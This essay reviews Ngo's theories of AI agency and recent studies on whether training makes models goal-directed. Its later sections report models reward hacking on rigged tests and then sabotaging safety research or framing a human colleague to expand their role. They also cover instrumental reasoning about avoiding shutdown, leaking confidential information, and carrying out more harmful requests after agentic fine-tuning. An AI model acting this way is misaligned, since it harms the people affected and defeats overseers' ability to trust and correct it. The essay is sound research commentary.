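Ngo's later work is mostly about how an agent's goals fit together. He argued that as an AI grows more intelligent, its goals will become more systematic and could eventually reduce to what he calls squiggle-maximisation, making as many copies as possible of some simple thing that people don't value.

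In *Coalitional agency*, published by August 2024, Ngo explains why AI systems might resist this. Agents have reason to protect their existing goals, but their concepts change as they learn. Suppose a medieval believer wants above all for his soul to go to heaven, then discovers that neither souls nor heaven exist. He can drop the goal or adapt it, for example into avoiding torture while he is alive. If he keeps it unchanged, he has to base his actions on ever more convoluted hypotheticals in which God exists after all.

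Ngo proposes thinking of an agent's goals as smaller agents that bargain with one another and with a general drive to make goals more systematic. Goals that gain influence early may keep it, just as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does. He compares such an agent to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since. He calls these ideas "speculative and vague". They assume that goals inside an AI can look after their own interests and keep agreements that nothing outside the AI enforces.

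If Ngo is right, self-modification may increase agency less than his 2020 argument suggests. An AI could become more agentic by settling its internal conflicts in favour of a single goal, but the parts of it that pursue other goals would have reason to resist. They might accept a compromise that serves all the goals, and Ngo thinks greater intelligence makes more such compromises possible. Whether an AI's agency compounds would then depend partly on how well its parts can bargain with each other.

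In 2025 Ngo presented coalitional agency as a step towards a single mathematical theory of how agents understand and influence the world. He wants the theory to be scale-free, meaning that the same principles would apply to the parts of a mind, a whole mind and a society. He adds in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that if the principles are scale-free, researchers can learn about them from economics, sociology and politics.

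Ngo's clearest change of mind by 2026 was about how to study AI. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) says he and others made a significant mistake by pushing so hard for engagement with the concepts of mainstream machine learning. In his retrospective on the field, *What just happened?*, he criticises alignment researchers for helping to advance AI capabilities. In the discussion that followed, he said that a better understanding of agency would have left researchers much less confused about strategy.

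One reader answered that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, though he accepted that some fields have stayed messy. Another reader, who had worked on the mathematical theory of agents since its early days, enjoyed it as mathematics and philosophy but doubted that it had much to do with the AI systems companies are building now.

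## Can an AI system learn agentic skills and remain a tool?

Even if agentic training is the easiest way to build a capable AI, developers might still be able to undo some of its effects. In 2020 Ngo proposed trying this with what he called a gradated curriculum. An AI would start in the training regime most likely to make it an agent, then move in steps towards the regime least likely to. He presented the idea as speculative brainstorming.

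### Starting with the dangerous training

Ngo described four regimes, which the AI would go through in this order:

| Training regime | What it offers | What it might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Competition among several agents | Rivals keep setting each other harder problems | Deception, manipulation or aggression |
| General tasks over long periods in a large simulated world | Broad skills and concepts | Large-scale goals |
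| Limited tasks, such as games | Concepts grounded in experience | Bounded goals, and perhaps no skill beyond the training tasks |
| Answering questions correctly | No practice at acting in the world | Perhaps no goals at all |

He thought the regimes at the top were the easiest routes to AGI and the most dangerous. He proposed using each one until the AI reached a certain level of competence, then moving it down to the next one.

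The plan depends on two hypotheses. One is that the safer regimes are hard mainly for an AI that starts out in them. A beginner rarely finds the right answer to a hard problem by chance, but an AI that is already intelligent can explore well enough to learn from occasional rewards. Ngo's example was Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before she was two and still earned a degree in four years. He suggested that evolution had already prepared her brain to learn from very little input, though he said he knew little about deafness or blindness.

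The other hypothesis is that the AI doesn't keep its dangerous characteristics after it moves to the next stage. Ngo was very uncertain about this, because an AI trained in fierce competition might stay competitive and agentic until someone actively prevented it. He suggested finding the parts of its network responsible for goal-directed thinking and removing them before the next stage. That would work only if those parts were separate from the ones responsible for understanding the world, and he hoped researchers would test whether they are.

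One reader doubted that even the question-answering regime was safe, because an AI that can write a good advertising slogan needs a model of human psychology and some way of searching for what will raise profits. Ngo replied that he was not very persuaded by accounts of how a question-answering system would come to pursue long-term goals.

He also noticed that developers were already training language models in roughly the opposite order, and they still do. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists the usual stages for leading models. A model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good examples. Reinforcement learning comes last, using people's ratings and then tasks with checkable answers. Models gained broad knowledge from text prediction without first competing in a simulated world, which suggests that developers did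 not need Ngo's curriculum for that purpose.

Brown and Young ran an experiment that bears on the second hypothesis. They trained small neural networks to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies to find a different one. When offered new pairs of objects, the retrained agents still favoured features of their first goal, even features the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned to value the new feature much less.

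This is some evidence against the hypothesis, but both stages rewarded the agents for seeking objects, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an agent moved from seeking objects to answering questions. A lasting preference for crosses is also very different from a lasting tendency to make ambitious plans.

### The dispute over tool AI

Nobody would need a curriculum like Ngo's if AI could be useful enough without being an agent. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that superhuman AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) describes as a system that explains the world from observations but never acts to please people or fulfil ideals. It could help with research and protect against misaligned agents that others build.

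The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents will tend to outcompete tools like these. A system that acts on its own conclusions is faster and cheaper than one that waits for a person to approve each step. Agents can also choose which data to collect and which calculations to run, so they may become better at thinking as well as acting.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also connect agency with learning, because every action tests what the agent expected to happen. Their example is AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. But AlphaZero supports Drexler's view equally well, since it became superhuman at board games without acquiring any goals beyond winning them. Chai and Railton add that people still set most AI systems' goals.

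Defenders of Bengio's approach say that agency is a matter of degree. Training a competent AI to raise a company's share price over several years would almost certainly produce a powerful agent, they argue, while scoring each answer only for accuracy, regardless of the answer's effects, would be much less likely to produce one. Sceptics respond that the less agentic method may need far more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra training could bring back some of the agency. It may also be easy to turn an accurate question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers.

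Boddy and Joseph would rather measure and limit agency directly. They suggest finding patterns inside a model that correspond to rigid preferences, independent operation and persistence, and then turning these up or down with "agency sliders". They have not yet shown that this works.

Experiments can test parts of this dispute, but they measure different things. A model could get better at long tasks without becoming more persistent, and it could improve in either way without becoming more harmful.

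### Do agentic skills carry over to new tasks?

The clearest positive result comes from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks, such as deciding which software subscriptions to renew. None of them involved software engineering. The researchers first trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, then used reinforcement learning.

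The model's success rate on office tasks it had not seen rose from 10.0 to 27.5 percent. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, it rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. The model also ran formal tests in 73 percent of its attempts, up from 38 percent, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before.

This result came from one model and one training run, and the researchers didn't establish which features of the office tasks helped. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives some idea of how far such gains transfer. Reinforcement learning in automatically generated environments raised scores by an average of 0.63 on unfamiliar optimisation problems, but by only 0.24 on problems that changed the structure of the decision and 0.16 on problems that restricted how the agent could investigate.

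Training a model on one task can also make it worse at others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study at Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time. Training on online shopping raised its success rate there by 23.6 percentage points but cut its success rate at simulated household tasks from 25.8 to 10.8 percent. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, cut its success rate at shopping from 34.4 to 15.0 percent.

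Surge's result may differ from Meta's because of the size of the model or the variety of its training. Surge's tasks covered 27 categories and many tools, while each of Meta's runs used a single environment. Liu and colleagues found that models did better outside their training environment when that environment required longer plans and gave them more information to sort through. Adding irrelevant details to the shopping environment raised the shopping-trained model's score on household tasks from 10.8 to 17.8 percent.

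Ngo's curriculum works only if skills survive a change in training and motives fade. In these experiments, skills often faded, while the preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents survived. The systems differ too much to establish a general pattern, but developers can't assume that later training will remove the motives and keep the skills.

### Does training make models more goal-directed?

A model that fails at a task may be incapable of it or may not be trying very hard. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere set out to separate these explanations. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as:

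goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of capabilities − random score)

Suppose random choices would produce a tower 12 cm high, and a model is able to build one 20 cm high. If it builds an 18 cm tower, its goal-directedness is (18 − 12)/(20 − 12), or 0.75. A less able model that could build only to 18 cm would score 1 for the same tower.

The researchers tested eight models on tasks with three to five simulated blocks. To estimate what each model could do, they also tested it on the separate steps, such as working out a block's height from unreliable measurements. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

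Most of the models therefore fell short of full goal-directedness, even on simple tasks. But the study compared finished models, most of them from 2024, and didn't test how training had affected them. It also measured effort towards a goal given in the prompt, which a good tool should show too. Ngo's goal-directed agency requires large-scale goals, and a model could score 1 on every block task without having any. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also examines what happens inside a model, because a lack of ability can hide goal-directed behaviour.

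Surge's study comes closer to testing the effect of training. In one task, a student's timetable could include only second-year courses. The untrained model correctly ruled out a first-year statistics course, then chose it anyway while fixing an overloaded semester. The trained model followed the rule. This looks like greater persistence towards a goal, but the researchers chose such examples from tasks where only the trained model had succeeded, and they had no overall measure of how well it kept track of its goals.

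If reinforcement learning made models more agentic in the dangerous sense, we might expect their responses to show more reasoning aimed at instrumental goals such as avoiding shutdown. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points in training. Each version responded to the same 76 scenarios, and another AI model judged whether each response showed such reasoning.

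The rate was 25.0 percent after the model had learned from examples, and 38.2 percent after it had learned from preferences between answers. It peaked at 46.1 percent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 percent by the end. In a larger version of the model, the rate started at 35.5 percent and ended at 22.4 percent. Reinforcement learning can therefore appear to encourage or discourage instrumental goals, depending on when the rate is measured.

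The exact rates are uncertain because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 percent of responses on average, and on 55 percent at the peak. The researchers also limited responses to 1,024 tokens. If later versions spent more tokens on reasoning, some responses may have reached the limit before giving a decision, which could explain part of the fall. Still, the result is evidence against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking.

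Agentic behaviour also requires consistency. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions many times and divided their errors into bias, which comes from consistently making the same mistake, and variance, which comes from inconsistency. They called variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have low error-incoherence.

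This share grew as models reasoned or acted for longer. That held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on tasks that included science questions and programming. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the inconsistency.

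Variance can make up a rising share of a model's error even as the model becomes less erratic overall. Suppose its error consists of 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, so error-incoherence is 25 percent. If training cuts both to 0.05, error-incoherence rises to 50 percent even though variance has halved. The tasks had known correct answers, and the researchers considered the rewards well specified. They worry that bias would dominate in very capable models if developers rewarded the wrong thing.

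The study supports Ngo's doubt that intelligence alone produces unified goals, and the researchers share his view that models have to be trained to act as optimisers. The study doesn't show how coherent a model would become if developers trained it specifically for long tasks.

### Does unwanted behaviour spread?

Some agentic training makes models more willing to do harm, even when the training tasks are harmless. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained three small models on examples of ordinary web browsing, then gave them both ordinary and harmful requests:

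| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

Part of the increase probably reflects greater ability, since a model that can barely use a website can't do much harm on one. Two of the models refused slightly more often after training. But ability can't explain all of the increase, because training Llama on programming instead raised the share of harmful tasks it carried out from 43.4 to 66.1 percent, while its success at ordinary tasks stayed at 71.8 percent.

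These models were obeying harmful instructions, which is different from pursuing goals of their own. A tool that does whatever anyone asks is dangerous because of its users, so the result is a warning about agentic training, but it doesn't show that the models stopped being tools.

In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested for behaviour that nobody had requested. She trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 harmless examples of tool use, then put it in a scenario where it could leak confidential information. It leaked in 15.5 percent of trials, up from 4.6 percent before training. The rate was 11.0 percent when a different AI model had written the examples and 7.3 percent when they came from a public dataset.

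All three datasets taught tool use, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on where the examples came from. Training on examples written by another model and containing harmful actions raised the leaking rate to 24.9 percent, and removing those actions barely lowered it. None of the trained models schemed against its developers in a separate set of tests. Dixit trained the models by imitation instead of reinforcement learning and tested leaking with a single prompt, so other training methods or prompts might give different results.

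Reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting flaws in how developers score a task, produces a broader change. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models that learned to do this in programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the basic effect by giving Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat.

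As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. Its behavior did not worsen in runs where it never learned to cheat, so reinforcement learning on programming tasks was not enough to cause the problem.

The model's interpretation of cheating also mattered. When the training instructions said reward hacking was acceptable, the model still cheated, but its behaviour elsewhere stayed about as good as that of models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny then tried teaching the model this idea beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models without this preparation. Another group found no measurable benefit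 from the instructions in the models it tested, so developers can't yet rely on such instructions.

These experiments support Ngo's emphasis on the training regime, but they also show that his four regimes leave out an important factor, which is what the scoring actually rewards. Jose and Stastny's cheating and non-cheating runs used the same kind of task, and only the cheating runs led to wider misbehaviour. Developers who want a tool need to consider this factor as well as how long or open-ended the tasks are.

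### When AI speeds up AI research

Agentic skills can also compound from one model to the next, because developers use current models to build better ones. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published an assessment of this process at Anthropic, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

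AI capability compounds when better models help researchers write code and run experiments, and the researchers then produce better models sooner. This doesn't require a model to want a more capable successor. Similarly, a workshop can use a lathe to make parts for a more precise lathe, and the machines improve because people want better ones.

The estimate also doesn't give the loop gain, because it only compares the speed of progress in two periods. Progress could still level off, even as AI does more of the work.

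Faster research could still make models more agentic if developers use it to create longer and more demanding training tasks. In that case the developers would be selecting for agency. Goal-directedness would compound only if a model's existing goals influenced its work in ways that made its successors pursue goals more strongly. To detect this, researchers would need to measure goal-directedness separately from capability in successive models and trace any increase to earlier models' choices.
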